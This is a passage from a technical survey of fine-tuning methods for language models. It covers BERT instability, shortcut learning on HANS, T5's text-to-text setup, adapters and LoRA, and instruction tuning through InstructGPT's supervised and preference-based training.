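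Researchers usually blamed the failures on catastrophic forgetting or on the small size of the datasets. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) tested both explanations in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*. In failed runs, BERT had become worse at predicting masked words, but its loss on the new task had stayed near ln 2, or 0.69, which is what a model gets by giving each of two labels a probability of one half. BERT had never learned the new task, so learning it could hardly have caused the forgetting. To test the effect of dataset size, they cut three datasets to 1,000 examples each. Many more runs failed when they trained for three epochs on these smaller sets, but nearly all the extra failures disappeared when they trained for as many steps as on the full dataset.

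They traced the failures to vanishing gradients. Early in a failed run, the gradients in the lower layers became so small that those layers practically stopped learning, while the top layers continued to change. One contributing cause was a missing correction in Adam, the optimiser that Devlin and colleagues used. Adam sets each step from running averages of the gradient and of its square. Both averages start at zero, so its designers included a correction that multiplies the learning rate at step t by

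√(1 − β₂ᵗ) / (1 − β₁ᵗ)

With the usual values, β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, this factor is 0.32 at the first step, 0.15 at the tenth and 0.31 at the hundredth, and it approaches 1 after a few thousand steps. The BERT recipe left it out, so the early steps were several times too large.

Mosbach and colleagues restored the correction, kept the learning rate at 0.00002 and trained for 20 epochs instead of three. Over 25 seeds, the average score rose from 50.9% to 67.3% on RTE and from 45.6 to 62.1 on CoLA, where the standard deviation fell from 25.6 points to 1.8. The best CoLA run improved much less, from 64.6 to 65.3, so the changes mainly prevent failed runs. The longer training did not cause harmful overfitting. On RTE, validation accuracy held up even when the training loss was close to zero. Howard and Ruder had seen the reverse with plain fine-tuning of their LSTM. On this evidence, the instability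 came from the training settings, and changing them fixed it without a new loss or new data.

### Right answers from the wrong rule

Even a stable run with a high test score may have learned something other than the intended task. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models trained on MNLI were relying on word overlap. Take this pair of sentences:

Premise: The judge was paid by the actor.

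Hypothesis: The actor paid the judge.

The premise implies the hypothesis. A model could get this right by processing the passive correctly, or by treating any sentence made from the premise's words as implied. If the premise becomes "The actor was paid by the judge", the words are the same, but it no longer implies the hypothesis. A model that relies on word overlap will give the same answer to both.

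McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS from 30 sentence templates, half of which produce pairs where overlap gives the wrong answer. They tested three forms of the shortcut: any overlap of words, a hypothesis that appears as an unbroken run of words in the premise, and a hypothesis that is a complete grammatical unit of the premise. They fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI and measured the percentage it got right:

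| Test | Shortcut gives the right answer | Shortcut gives the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| HANS, word overlap | 95 | 16 |
| HANS, unbroken run of words | 99 | 4 |
| HANS, grammatical unit | 98 | 16 |

The same model scored 84% on MNLI's own test set. Guessing would give 50% on HANS. BERT got no pairs right when the two sentences only swapped subject and object, as in "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators". The sentences aren't especially hard for people. Three linguists averaged 97%, and paid online workers 76%, with about the same accuracy whether or not the shortcut worked.

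The MNLI training data encouraged the word-overlap shortcut, since 2,158 examples support it and 261 contradict it, making it right 89% of the time when it applies. About half of the exceptions have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model could handle them with a second shortcut. Cross-entropy loss depends only on the probability the model gives the correct label, regardless of the rule it used, and these two shortcuts together leave very little loss to reduce.

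When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 examples built like those in HANS to the 393,000 in MNLI, BERT's scores rounded to 100% on every part of HANS, and its MNLI score did not fall. The failure was therefore not a fixed limit of the network or of supervised fine-tuning. It is less clear how well the training generalized, because the added examples came from the same templates as the test. On a separate test set of sentences comparing two things, such as a cat and a dog, accuracy on pairs where word overlap suggests the wrong answer rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. When the researchers left some templates out of the added data, BERT handled some of the missing ones well and failed completely on others.

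### Fine-tuning can distort what pretraining learned

Part of the trouble with unfamiliar test data may come from changing all the weights at once. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared full fine-tuning with linear probing, which trains only the output layer. They also tried doing one after the other: training the output layer first, then all the weights. These are their average accuracies, in percent:

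| Method | Test data like the training data | Out-of-distribution tests |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear probing | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Probing, then fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 |

A model with two inputs and one feature shows how the distortion arises. Suppose the right answer is x₁ + x₂, and pretraining has produced the perfect feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ with b₁ = b₂ = 1. The output layer multiplies this feature by a weight v, which starts at 0 and should be 1. In the training data, x₂ is always 0.

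Linear probing can change only v, so it reaches v = 1 and gives the correct output for every input. Full fine-tuning changes v and b₁ together until their product is 1. With very small steps, it ends at v = 0.79 and b₁ = 1.27. Because x₂ never appears in training, the gradient for b₂ is always zero and b₂ stays at 1. The fine-tuned model fits the training data perfectly but outputs 0.79 instead of 1 when x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 1. If fine-tuning had started from the probed value v = 1, the loss would have been zero from the beginning and no weights would have changed.

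Stopping fine-tuning early doesn't solve the problem. Even when Kumar and colleagues chose the stopping point and learning rate using the out-of-distribution test itself, which gives fine-tuning an advantage, fine-tuning averaged 61.3% against 67.1% for probing. Full fine-tuning did better than probing when the pretrained features were poorer or the new test closely resembled the training data. Like the two-step remedy, gradual unfreezing in ULMFiT trains the last layer first.

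All ten of the out-of-distribution tests used images, so the figures don't show how much distortion occurs in language models. Distortion probably doesn't explain much of BERT's failure on HANS. A model can fit most of MNLI with the overlap rule whether or not its pretrained features have changed, and the remedy that worked was different data.

### Small classifiers against prompted models

Users can now describe a classification task to a large language model, with a few examples or none. *Navigating the Prompt Space* (2026) reports that social scientists have shifted to this approach from training a classifier for each project, and links the shift to the accuracy of recent models.

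Small fine-tuned models still do well on standard tasks with plenty of labels. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) compared BERT and two close relatives with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four datasets, including the IMDb, AG and DBpedia sets that Howard and Ruder used. The fine-tuned models matched or beat the prompted ones and were faster and cheaper to run. Neither of the large models is among the strongest available in late 2026, but even a stronger model could improve little on IMDb, AG and DBpedia, where ULMFiT already had error rates of 5% or less.

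Results are more mixed on harder tasks. *Do BERT-Like Bidirectional Models Still Perform Better on Text Classification* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that BERT-like models often outperformed large models on six difficult datasets. BERT-like models did best when the label depended on patterns in the text, and large models when it depended on deeper meaning or knowledge of the world.

*Reading Anxiety or Reading the Label?* (2026) compared fine-tuned BERT-base with newer models on detecting anxiety in social media posts. Claude Sonnet 5, given no examples, had an F1 score of 0.846, compared with 0.824 for BERT-base and 0.806 for GPT-5.6-luna. When the researchers deleted keywords from the posts, BERT-base fell to 0.694. Some drop is expected, because the deletions also remove real evidence of anxiety, but a drop of 13 points suggests that the classifier relied heavily on a few words,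 much as the MNLI models relied on overlap.

Small models are still used even where large ones are more accurate, because they are cheaper and faster. *WildSEEK* (2026) fine-tuned ModernBERT, a recent successor to BERT, to sort users' queries by type after prompting without examples gave unsatisfactory results. The fine-tuned model made about 1,000 predictions in 11 seconds. *Best of Both Worlds* (2026) used a fine-tuned model for most survey answers and sent those where its confidence was below 0.5 to GPT-3.5, by then an old model. The combination reached an F1 score of 97.5% at 4.4% of the inference cost of using GPT-3.5 for everything.

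These results all depend on labelled examples of the task. On *BTZSC* (2026), a benchmark for classifying texts without labelled examples, BERT-large averaged an F1 score of only 0.40. Fine-tuning it on entailment data raised the average to 0.57.

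## T5: every task as text in and text out

GPT and BERT each used one pretrained network for many tasks, but the output layer still depended on the task. Raffel and colleagues removed this difference in T5 (Text-to-Text Transfer Transformer), which takes text as input and produces text as output for every task. Their main purpose was to compare existing ways of pretraining and fine-tuning, and the single format let them do so on a large scale.

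### Turning tasks into text

Each input begins with a short prefix that names the task. These are some of the formats:

| Task | Input | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | translate English to German: That is good. | Das ist gut. |
| Entailment (MNLI) | mnli premise: The judge was paid by the actor. hypothesis: The actor paid the judge. | entailment |
| Grammar (CoLA) | cola sentence: John made Bill master of himself. | acceptable |
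| Similarity (STS-B) | stsb sentence1: (a sentence) sentence2: (another sentence) | 3.2 |
| Summarisation | summarize: (a news story) | (its summary) |

For MNLI, BERT's output layer gives three probabilities, one for each label. T5 has to write the label as text, so it could in principle answer "hamburger". Raffel and colleagues would have counted that as wrong, but none of their trained models gave an answer outside the list of labels. Changing the wording of the task prefixes made little difference.

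The similarity task took more adjustment because its answers are numbers from 1 to 5. Most of the scores were multiples of 0.2, so the researchers rounded every score to the nearest 0.2 and wrote it as a string. A score of 2.57 became "2.6", and the task became a choice among 21 strings. Cross-entropy doesn't account for how far a wrong number is from the right one, so the model has to learn from the examples that "2.4" is a better guess than "5.0" when the answer is "2.6". Even so, the largest T5 model set a record on this task.

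Converting one task to this format meant losing some data. The pronoun task WSC asks whether a pronoun refers to a particular noun, true or false. In the T5 version, the model writes out the noun instead. In "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", the target for "they" is "The city councilmen". Raffel and colleagues dropped the examples labeled "false", roughly half of the training set, because those labels didn't identify the correct noun.

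Because every target is a sequence of tokens from the same vocabulary, all the tasks can use the same cross-entropy loss with teacher forcing, output layer, optimiser and method of generating answers. The format also covers translation and summarisation, where the possible outputs can't be listed in advance. Training on several tasks at once only requires mixing their datasets.

### Pretraining on gaps in web text

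T5 is an encoder-decoder, the original form of the Transformer. The encoder processes the input with attention in both directions, as in BERT. The decoder generates the output from left to right, attending to its own earlier tokens and to the encoder's results. The standard version in the experiments has 12 layers in each half and 220 million weights, about twice as many as BERT-base.

For pretraining, Raffel and colleagues built the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4) from one month of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark. They also dropped pages that were very short, were not in English, or contained obscene words or a curly bracket, which usually means computer code. About 750 gigabytes of text remained. A model pretrained without most of this filtering did worse on all seven of their summary measures.

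The pretraining task hides 15% of the tokens, as BERT's does, but the network writes out the missing pieces. Suppose the program removes "for inviting" and "last" from "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week". With letters standing for special marker tokens, the input and target are:

Input: Thank you (A) me to your party (B) week.

Target: (A) for inviting (B) last (C)

In most of the experiments, the program picked each hidden token independently, so long gaps were rare. For the final models, it hid spans of consecutive tokens with an average length of three. A text of 500 tokens then has 75 hidden tokens in 25 spans. This method, called span corruption, gave slightly better results on most tasks other than translation. It also shortened the sequences, which made training faster.

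The choice of pretraining text could matter more than these details. MultiRC asks questions about short passages, many of them from fiction. When Raffel and colleagues pretrained on Wikipedia and books instead of C4, the share of MultiRC questions answered entirely correctly rose from 26% to 51%. The fine-tuning data and procedure were the same in both cases, so a low score after fine-tuning can be due to the pretraining text.

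### Fine-tuning and its alternatives

The standard model was pretrained for 524,288 (2¹⁹) steps on about 34 billion tokens. Fine-tuning ran for half as many steps at a constant learning rate of 0.001, a tenth of the peak pretraining rate and slightly below the final pretraining rate. At 128 sequences per step, fine-tuning on GLUE made at least 35 passes over its combined training sets. Because the run was so long, it was important to choose the best checkpoint on small datasets.

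The table compares this procedure with several others. SuperGLUE is a successor to GLUE with harder tasks. SQuAD consists of questions about Wikipedia passages, and its column gives the percentage of answers that exactly match a reference answer. The last three columns show results for translation from English, scored by BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation.

| Training | GLUE | SuperGLUE | SQuAD | German | French | Romanian |
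|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, then fine-tuning all weights | 83.28 | 71.36 | 80.88 | 26.98 | 39.82 | 27.65 |
| No pretraining | 66.22 | 53.04 | 50.31 | 25.86 | 39.77 | 24.04 |
| Gradual unfreezing | 82.50 | 70.79 | 79.17 | 26.71 | 39.02 | 26.93 |
| Adapters, size 32 | 80.52 | 60.40 | 79.32 | 13.84 | 17.88 | 15.54 |
| Adapters, size 128 | 81.51 | 63.03 | 79.47 | 19.83 | 27.50 | 22.63 |
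| Adapters, size 512 | 81.54 | 64.30 | 79.18 | 23.45 | 33.98 | 25.81 |
| Multi-task training only | 81.42 | 67.30 | 79.78 | 25.21 | 36.30 | 27.76 |
| Multi-task pretraining, then fine-tuning | 83.11 | 71.03 | 80.26 | 27.08 | 39.80 | 28.07 |

Raffel and colleagues trained the standard model ten times from scratch to estimate how much scores vary by chance. The standard deviation was 0.24 on GLUE, 0.42 on SuperGLUE, 0.34 on SQuAD and about 0.1 on each translation task.

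Pretraining raised T5's score by 17 points on GLUE and 31 on SQuAD. On English-to-French translation it added only 0.05 points, well within the variation between runs. The French dataset is large enough for a network to learn the task from it alone, and the pretraining text was in English. Translation into Romanian, which had far fewer training examples, improved by 3.6 points.

Gradual unfreezing, which ULMFiT used to protect pretrained layers, gave T5 slightly worse results than training all the weights from the start of fine-tuning. Raffel and colleagues divided fine-tuning into 12 equal periods and unfroze one more layer of the encoder and decoder in each. The drop in score on SuperGLUE was close to the variation between runs, but the drops on GLUE and translation into French were several times that variation. They noted that a better-tuned schedule might have helped.

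Adapters are small layers added to a model and trained while its original weights stay frozen. Their size is the width of the added layer. Even the smallest adapter nearly matched full fine-tuning on SQuAD, but on translation into French it scored less than half as high as full fine-tuning, and each increase in size helped. A model pretrained on English has much more to learn to write French than to copy an answer from an English passage. The paper's main table also has a row for size 2,048, but it repeats the scores for 128, evidently by mistake.

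### Mixing tasks

Training on all the tasks together avoids a separate fine-tuning run for each, but someone has to decide how often each dataset appears. If the program draws examples in proportion to dataset size, the largest datasets crowd out the rest. If it draws equally from every dataset, it repeats the small ones until the model memorises them. Raffel and colleagues used a compromise in which a dataset's size counts only up to a limit K:

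r_m = min(e_m, K) / Σₙ min(eₙ, K)

where e_m is the number of examples in dataset m and r_m is the probability of drawing from it. For three datasets and K = 2¹⁹, or 524,288, the formula gives:

| Examples | Counted as | Share of training | Share without a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.16% | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 15.99% | 0.99% |
| 10,000,000 | 524,288 | 83.85% | 99.00% |

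The counted sizes add up to 625,288. After that many draws, the model has gone through each of the two smaller datasets about once and through 5% of the largest. A lower K would raise the smaller datasets' shares, but training would repeat them more often. In the actual experiments, the mixture also included the unlabelled C4 text, and the same limit capped its size.

No single K suited every task. The GLUE score peaked at 81.67 with K = 2¹⁸, while French translation kept improving up to the highest value tested, 2²¹. Another method raised each r_m to the power 1/T and rescaled the results to add up to 1, which moves the shares closer together. With T = 2, this scored 81.90 on GLUE. Drawing equally from all the datasets scored 76.13.

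All of these mixtures scored below separate fine-tuning on GLUE. With K = 2¹⁹, the mixture scored 81.42 against 83.28 for separate fine-tuning, with the same total number of steps. The researchers chose the best saved copy of the model separately for each task, so using a single copy for every task could do no better and might widen the gap.

Adding fine-tuning on each task after multi-task training nearly closed the gap, with 83.11 on GLUE. The result was nearly as good when the earlier mixture left out the task that the model would later fine-tune on. Labelled tasks could not replace unlabelled text, however: without C4 in the mixture, GLUE fell to 79.93 even after fine-tuning. (Researchers later trained T5 on many tasks phrased as instructions, with the different aim of handling new tasks without any fine-tuning.)

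### Eleven billion weights

For their final models, Raffel and colleagues pretrained on about a trillion tokens, 30 times as many as before, and increased the size to 11 billion weights. They used span corruption, included labelled tasks in pretraining and fine-tuned on each GLUE and SuperGLUE task separately. The largest model set records on 18 of 24 tasks. These are some of the test scores:

| Model | GLUE | SuperGLUE | COPA | WSC | German | Romanian |
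|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million weights | 77.4 | 63.3 | 46.0 | 70.5 | 26.7 | 26.8 |
| 220 million | 82.7 | 76.2 | 71.2 | 80.8 | 30.9 | 28.0 |
| 770 million | 86.4 | 82.3 | 83.4 | 86.3 | 32.0 | 28.1 |
| 3 billion | 88.5 | 86.4 | 92.0 | 90.4 | 31.8 | 28.2 |
| 11 billion | 90.3 | 88.9 | 94.8 | 93.8 | 32.1 | 28.1 |
| Best earlier system | 89.4 | 84.6 | 90.6 | 89.0 | 33.8 | 38.5 |

SuperGLUE's tasks were chosen to be beyond the systems of the time but solvable by most college-educated English speakers. People averaged 89.8 on the benchmark, so T5 came within a point of them. Other models passed the human average in early 2021.

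On individual tasks, T5 differed from people by more than that average suggests, in both directions. People score 100% on COPA, which asks for the more likely cause or effect of an event, and on the pronoun task WSC. T5 scored five or six points lower on both. It made up for this by beating people by a wide margin on two reading tasks, MultiRC and ReCoRD. Raffel and colleagues suspected that the scoring of those tasks favours machine answers.

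COPA also shows how much the result of fine-tuning depends on the model's size. The smallest T5 scored 46%, no better than guessing between two options, and the largest scored 94.8%. Someone who tried only the smallest model might have concluded that fine-tuning could not teach the task.

T5 set no records in translation, and increasing its size beyond a certain point made little difference. Its English-to-Romanian score rose by only 1.3 points from the smallest model to the largest and stayed ten points below the record. The best earlier systems had used text in the target language, often through back-translation, in which a model translates real text in that language into English to create more training pairs. T5 was pretrained only on English text, and making the model larger did not compensate for the lack of text in the target language.

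### What changing one thing at a time leaves out

Raffel and colleagues started from a standard set-up and changed one part at a time, since testing every combination would have taken far too much computation. They acknowledged that this approach can miss interactions between changes. For example, the second-best pretraining task for a small network might be the best for a large one. Nearly all the comparisons used models with about 220 million weights, while the largest final model had 50 times as many.

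In T5's comparison of network designs, the encoder-decoder scored 83.28 on GLUE and a plain left-to-right language model scored 74.70 after the same kind of pretraining. The language model had half as many weights but needed about the same computation. Nearly all of today's chatbots still use the left-to-right design, but at sizes and with amounts of text that this comparison did not cover.

The final models differ from the standard model in several ways at once. To separate the effect of the extra data from that of the other changes, Raffel and colleagues also pretrained the standard model on a trillion tokens. It scored 84.80 on GLUE, against 85.97 for the final model of the same size. The other changes therefore helped, but the experiment doesn't show how much span corruption, labelled tasks in pretraining and separate fine-tuning each contributed.

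### Adapters: training a few added layers

Full fine-tuning of the largest T5 produces another 11 billion weights for every task. Adapters were already an answer to this problem for BERT. Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, inserted two of them into every layer of BERT-large and froze nearly everything else. An adapter takes a list of d numbers, h, and computes

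output = h + W_up f(W_down h)

where W_down reduces the list to m numbers, f is a simple nonlinear function and W_up expands the list back to d. The weights start close to zero, so the output is almost equal to h and the pretrained network works as before. When the starting weights were too large, training could fail.

Each adapter has 2md + d + m weights, including bias terms. BERT-large has d = 1,024, so an adapter with m = 64 has 132,160 weights. The 48 adapters in its 24 layers have 6.3 million weights in total, or about 2% of the network.

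Houlsby and colleagues chose the best adapter size for each task from 8, 64 and 256 and scored 80.0 on GLUE, compared with 80.4 for full fine-tuning. On average, they trained 3.6% as many weights per task. The model and adapters for nine tasks totalled 1.3 times the size of BERT, while full fine-tuning needed nine complete copies. Adapters trailed by 1.8 points on one of the two test sets for MNLI, the task with the most training data, and led by 1.4 on RTE, which has the least. Because the original weights stay frozen, removing the adapters restores the original model, which in one sense rules out catastrophic forgetting.

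The added adapter layers slow the model down, because each can run only after the layer before it has finished. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) measured this on a medium-sized GPT-2, a successor to GPT. Adapters made the network 21% to 30% slower when it processed one short text at a time, but 2% to 3% slower when it processed 32 longer texts at once.

### LoRA: a small change to a large matrix

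LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, adds no layers. Most of a Transformer's weights are in large matrices, and full fine-tuning can change every entry of each one. Hu and colleagues froze the original matrix W₀ and learned the change as a product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where r is the rank. At rank 1, B is a single column and A is a single row. For example, multiplying the column (1, 2, 3) by the row (4, 5, 6) gives a matrix with the rows (4, 5, 6), (8, 10, 12) and (12, 15, 18). Six numbers determine all nine entries, but every row has to be a multiple of the same row. A higher rank allows more varied changes.

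B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the pretrained model. The program multiplies BA by a constant divided by the rank r, which reduces the need to adjust the learning rate when r changes. After training, one can add BA to W₀ once and store the result, so the model runs exactly as fast as the pretrained model.

Hu and colleagues tested LoRA on GPT-3, OpenAI's model with 175 billion weights. Its attention matrices have 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns, or 151 million entries each. At rank 1, the change to such a matrix takes only 2 × 12,288 = 24,576 numbers. Adapting the query and value matrices in all 96 layers means 192 matrices, so the total is

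2 × 192 × 12,288 × 1 = 4,718,592

or about 0.003% of the model. The table gives validation results on three tasks: turning questions into database queries (WikiSQL), entailment (MNLI) and summarising conversations (SAMSum).

| Method | Weights trained | WikiSQL | MNLI | SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 175 billion | 73.8 | 89.5 | 52.0 |
| Bias terms only | 14.2 million | 71.3 | 91.0 | 51.3 |
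| Adapters | 40.1 million | 73.2 | 91.5 | 53.2 |
| LoRA | 4.7 million | 73.4 | 91.7 | 53.8 |
| LoRA | 37.7 million | 74.0 | 91.6 | 53.4 |

LoRA matched full fine-tuning on WikiSQL, where results vary by about half a point, and beat it on the other two datasets. The MNLI result is a little suspicious, though, because training only the bias terms also beat full fine-tuning there, by 1.5 points. This suggests that full fine-tuning may not have been run with the best settings.

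Memory use during training fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. At rank 4, the saved changes for one task took 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for a full copy of the model. A hundred adapted versions sharing one base model would need about 354 gigabytes, while a hundred full copies would need 35 terabytes.

When Hu and colleagues adapted both the query and value matrices, raising the rank from 1 to 64 made almost no difference on WikiSQL or MNLI. They didn't expect this to hold everywhere, and wrote that retraining the whole model could certainly do better than a small rank if the new task were in a different language from the pretraining text. T5's adapters had already given a similar result, with the small ones doing well on English questions and badly on French.

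### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

Evidence on larger datasets was less favourable. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Frankle, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on programming and mathematics, using both about 100,000 prompts with answers and about 20 billion tokens of plain text. With LoRA, the model learned less of the new material but kept more of its earlier abilities.

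*LoRA Without Regret*, a September 2025 report from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, looked for the point where LoRA stops matching full fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on one dataset of instructions and another of reasoning traces. They tried ranks from 1 to 512 and searched for the best learning rate for each. On small and medium-sized datasets, LoRA with a high enough rank reached the same loss as full fine-tuning in the same number of steps.

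LoRA's results depend on which matrices it changes. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices, and many others did the same. Thinking Machines Lab got clearly better results by applying LoRA to the feed-forward layers, which hold most of a Transformer's weights. On an 8-billion-weight Llama model, LoRA on the feed-forward layers with 240 million trained weights beat LoRA on the attention matrices with 250 million, so the number of trained weights can't explain the difference.

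Low-rank LoRA runs kept up with full fine-tuning at first but fell behind as they trained on more data, sooner at lower ranks. Earlier work found that networks can store about two bits per weight, and typical training text carries about one bit per token for a language model. Rank-1 LoRA on every matrix of the 8-billion-weight Llama has about 3 million weights, so it could memorise roughly 6 million tokens. Rank 256 has 700 million weights, enough for about 1.4 billion tokens. Learning a general skill should take less capacity than memorising the data, and Thinking Machines Lab could not yet predict exactly when LoRA would fall behind.

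In some experiments, using a large batch of examples at each step also hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, and a higher rank did not help. This may matter little in practice, since both methods did best with small batches.

LoRA's best learning rate was consistently about ten times that of full fine-tuning, so a comparison that uses the same rate for both can make LoRA look worse than it is. The T5 comparison may have understated adapters in a similar way. Because it changed one thing at a time, its adapters were trained at the rate chosen for full fine-tuning, whereas Houlsby and colleagues had tried several rates for theirs. The learning rate probably doesn't explain the whole gap in translation, because the scores rose so steadily with adapter size.

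LoRA also needs less computation per step. For an N × N matrix, full fine-tuning takes about 3N² multiplications per token: N² to compute the output, N² to pass the gradient back to earlier layers and N² to compute the gradient for the matrix itself. LoRA replaces the last part with work on the two thin matrices, for a total of 2N² + 6Nr. With N = 4,096 and r = 32, this is 68% as many multiplications as full fine-tuning. Hugging Face's documentation for its training library includes a guide, also called *LoRA Without Regret*, that explains how to reproduce the results.

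For supervised fine-tuning, Thinking Machines Lab measured loss on text, not the quality of generated answers. When the two methods have equal loss, their answers are likely, but not certain, to be equally good. Equal loss also doesn't show whether the methods forget equally or do equally well on out-of-distribution tests.

The researchers also tried reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, measuring the share of correct answers. LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1. They had expected this, because a right-or-wrong score gives at most one bit of information per answer, however long the answer is. In one experiment, 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each supplied at most 320,000 bits, about a tenth of the number of weights in the rank-1 LoRA. A demonstration provides information with every token, so supervised fine-tuning can use up a small adapter's capacity much sooner.

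## InstructGPT: from task labels to written demonstrations

T5 wrote all its answers as text, but many of those answers were still labels, and each prefix named a task from the training data. In 2021, two teams replaced the prefixes with ordinary instructions to test whether a model fine-tuned on many tasks phrased this way could handle a kind of task it had never trained on.

### Tasks phrased as instructions

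In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) called the method instruction tuning and their model FLAN. They started from LaMDA-PT, a left-to-right Google model with 137 billion weights, and sorted 62 existing datasets into 12 groups by type of task. For each dataset, they wrote ten templates by hand that worded the same examples differently. If a task had fixed labels, the prompt ended with a list of them.

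The FLAN model tested on entailment was trained without any entailment datasets, and also without the paraphrase datasets, which are very similar. A separate model was trained for each group of tasks tested.

FLAN beat GPT-3, a larger model, on 20 of 25 datasets when both worked zero-shot (without worked examples in the prompt). For this count, Wei and colleagues used the template that did best on validation data. The table instead gives FLAN's average scores over several templates. Comparing FLAN with LaMDA-PT shows the effect of fine-tuning more clearly, because LaMDA-PT is the same model before fine-tuning.

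| Test | LaMDA-PT, no examples | LaMDA-PT, examples in the prompt | FLAN, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 18.4 | 55.1 | 55.0 |
| English-to-French translation | 11.2 | 31.5 | 32.9 |
| StoryCloze (choosing a story's ending) | 79.5 | 83.7 | 92.2 |
| ANLI, first round (entailment) | 39.6 | 39.0 | 47.7 |

With ten examples in the prompt, LaMDA-PT answered as many TriviaQA questions correctly as it did after instruction tuning, so the pretrained model evidently already contained many of the answers. On ANLI, instruction tuning helped but examples in the prompt did not, so instruction tuning does more than save users the trouble of writing examples.

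FLAN's performance on held-out tasks depended on the instructions in its training prompts. It averaged 55.2 over four groups of these tasks, compared with at most 47.0 when the training prompts gave only the name of the task and dataset, and 37.3 when they gave only the input. Instruction tuning helped least where the task already resembled pretraining. FLAN beat LaMDA-PT on only three of seven tests of commonsense reasoning and pronoun resolution, many of which ask the model to finish a sentence.

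Instruction tuning also made small models worse at held-out tasks. Wei and colleagues repeated the experiment at five model sizes. Performance improved at 68 and 137 billion weights but fell at 8 billion and below. They suggested that learning the roughly 40 training tasks might use up a small model's whole capacity.

Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, found the opposite with T0, a model based on T5. T0 has 11 billion weights, but even a version with 3 billion improved on held-out tasks, so a lack of capacity can't be the general explanation. Sanh and colleagues suggested that the results differed because T5 had learned to fill gaps in text before it learned to continue text, and because their prompts were more varied. They had collected 2,073 prompts for 177 datasets from 36 contributors, whom they encouraged to be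 creative. In one prompt for spotting duplicate questions, the user poses as an administrator of the website Quora who wants to know whether to merge two posts.

Sanh and colleagues trained T0 on 39 of these datasets and held out four kinds of task, including entailment. On those tasks, T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets with a sixteenth of the weights. They reported T0's median score over all the prompts for a dataset, while GPT-3's published scores came from one prompt each. When they gave GPT-3 ten prompts for the entailment task RTE, the published prompt scored 58.8% and the other nine had a median of 53%, close to guessing.

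### Answers written by contractors

Most of the datasets behind FLAN and T0 have answers that a program can score, such as a label or a short phrase. In contrast, about 57% of the prompts OpenAI's customers sent were for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and about 18% were for classification or question answering, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). Ouyang and colleagues turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, starting with supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations.

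About 40 contractors wrote the demonstrations. OpenAI hired them through Upwork and Scale AI after testing how well they recognised sensitive content and how often they agreed with the researchers' rankings of answers. The contractors also wrote 11,295 of the 12,725 training prompts, because customers rarely sent instructions to the original GPT-3. The remaining prompts came from customers.

The demonstrations were short, with a median length of 18 tokens for contractors' prompts and 39 for customers' prompts. Many of the contractors' prompts contained worked examples, and the researchers made several training items from one instruction by varying the examples. The set therefore had fewer than 12,725 distinct instructions.

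Ouyang and colleagues trained for 16 epochs. Validation loss rose after the first epoch, the usual sign of overfitting. But people's ratings of the answers kept improving with more epochs, and so did the scores from a model trained to predict those ratings. The researchers used these scores to choose the final model.

A likely reason for the mismatch is that the loss measures the probability of one particular answer when many others would be just as good. Suppose half the contractors begin a reply with "Yes" and half with "Sure". A model that gives each word a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69 on that token. If further training moves the probabilities to 0.99 and 0.01, the average loss rises to 2.31, although the replies are no worse. They may even improve, because a more confident model is less likely to pick an odd word. This problem rarely arises with class labels, which have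 one right answer.

### The supervised model against the full pipeline

After supervised fine-tuning, Ouyang and colleagues collected rankings. Contractors saw between four and nine answers to the same prompt and put them in order. A reward model with 6 billion weights then learned to give each answer a score r, using the loss

L = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where y_w is the answer the contractor preferred, y_l is the other answer and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). If the preferred answer scores one point higher, the reward model puts the chance of that preference at 73%.

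The last stage, reinforcement learning, trained the language model to increase

r(x, y) − β log(p_RL(y | x) / p_SFT(y | x))

where p_RL is the probability that the model in training gives the answer and p_SFT is the probability that the supervised model gave it. The second term discourages the model from drifting far from its starting point in search of high scores. With β = 0.02, making an answer a hundred times more probable costs about 0.09 points. The final version of InstructGPT also kept training on some pretraining text.

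Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to the supervised model's 73.4% of the time, with both models at 175 billion weights. The supervised model did better than GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had a carefully chosen prompt with examples. It also beat versions of GPT-3 that Ouyang and colleagues had fine-tuned on about a million examples each from the FLAN and T0 datasets. The supervised model's demonstrations were far fewer but closer to what customers asked for. Contractors preferred the FLAN version to the supervised model 29.8% of the time and the T0 version 26.8% of the time.

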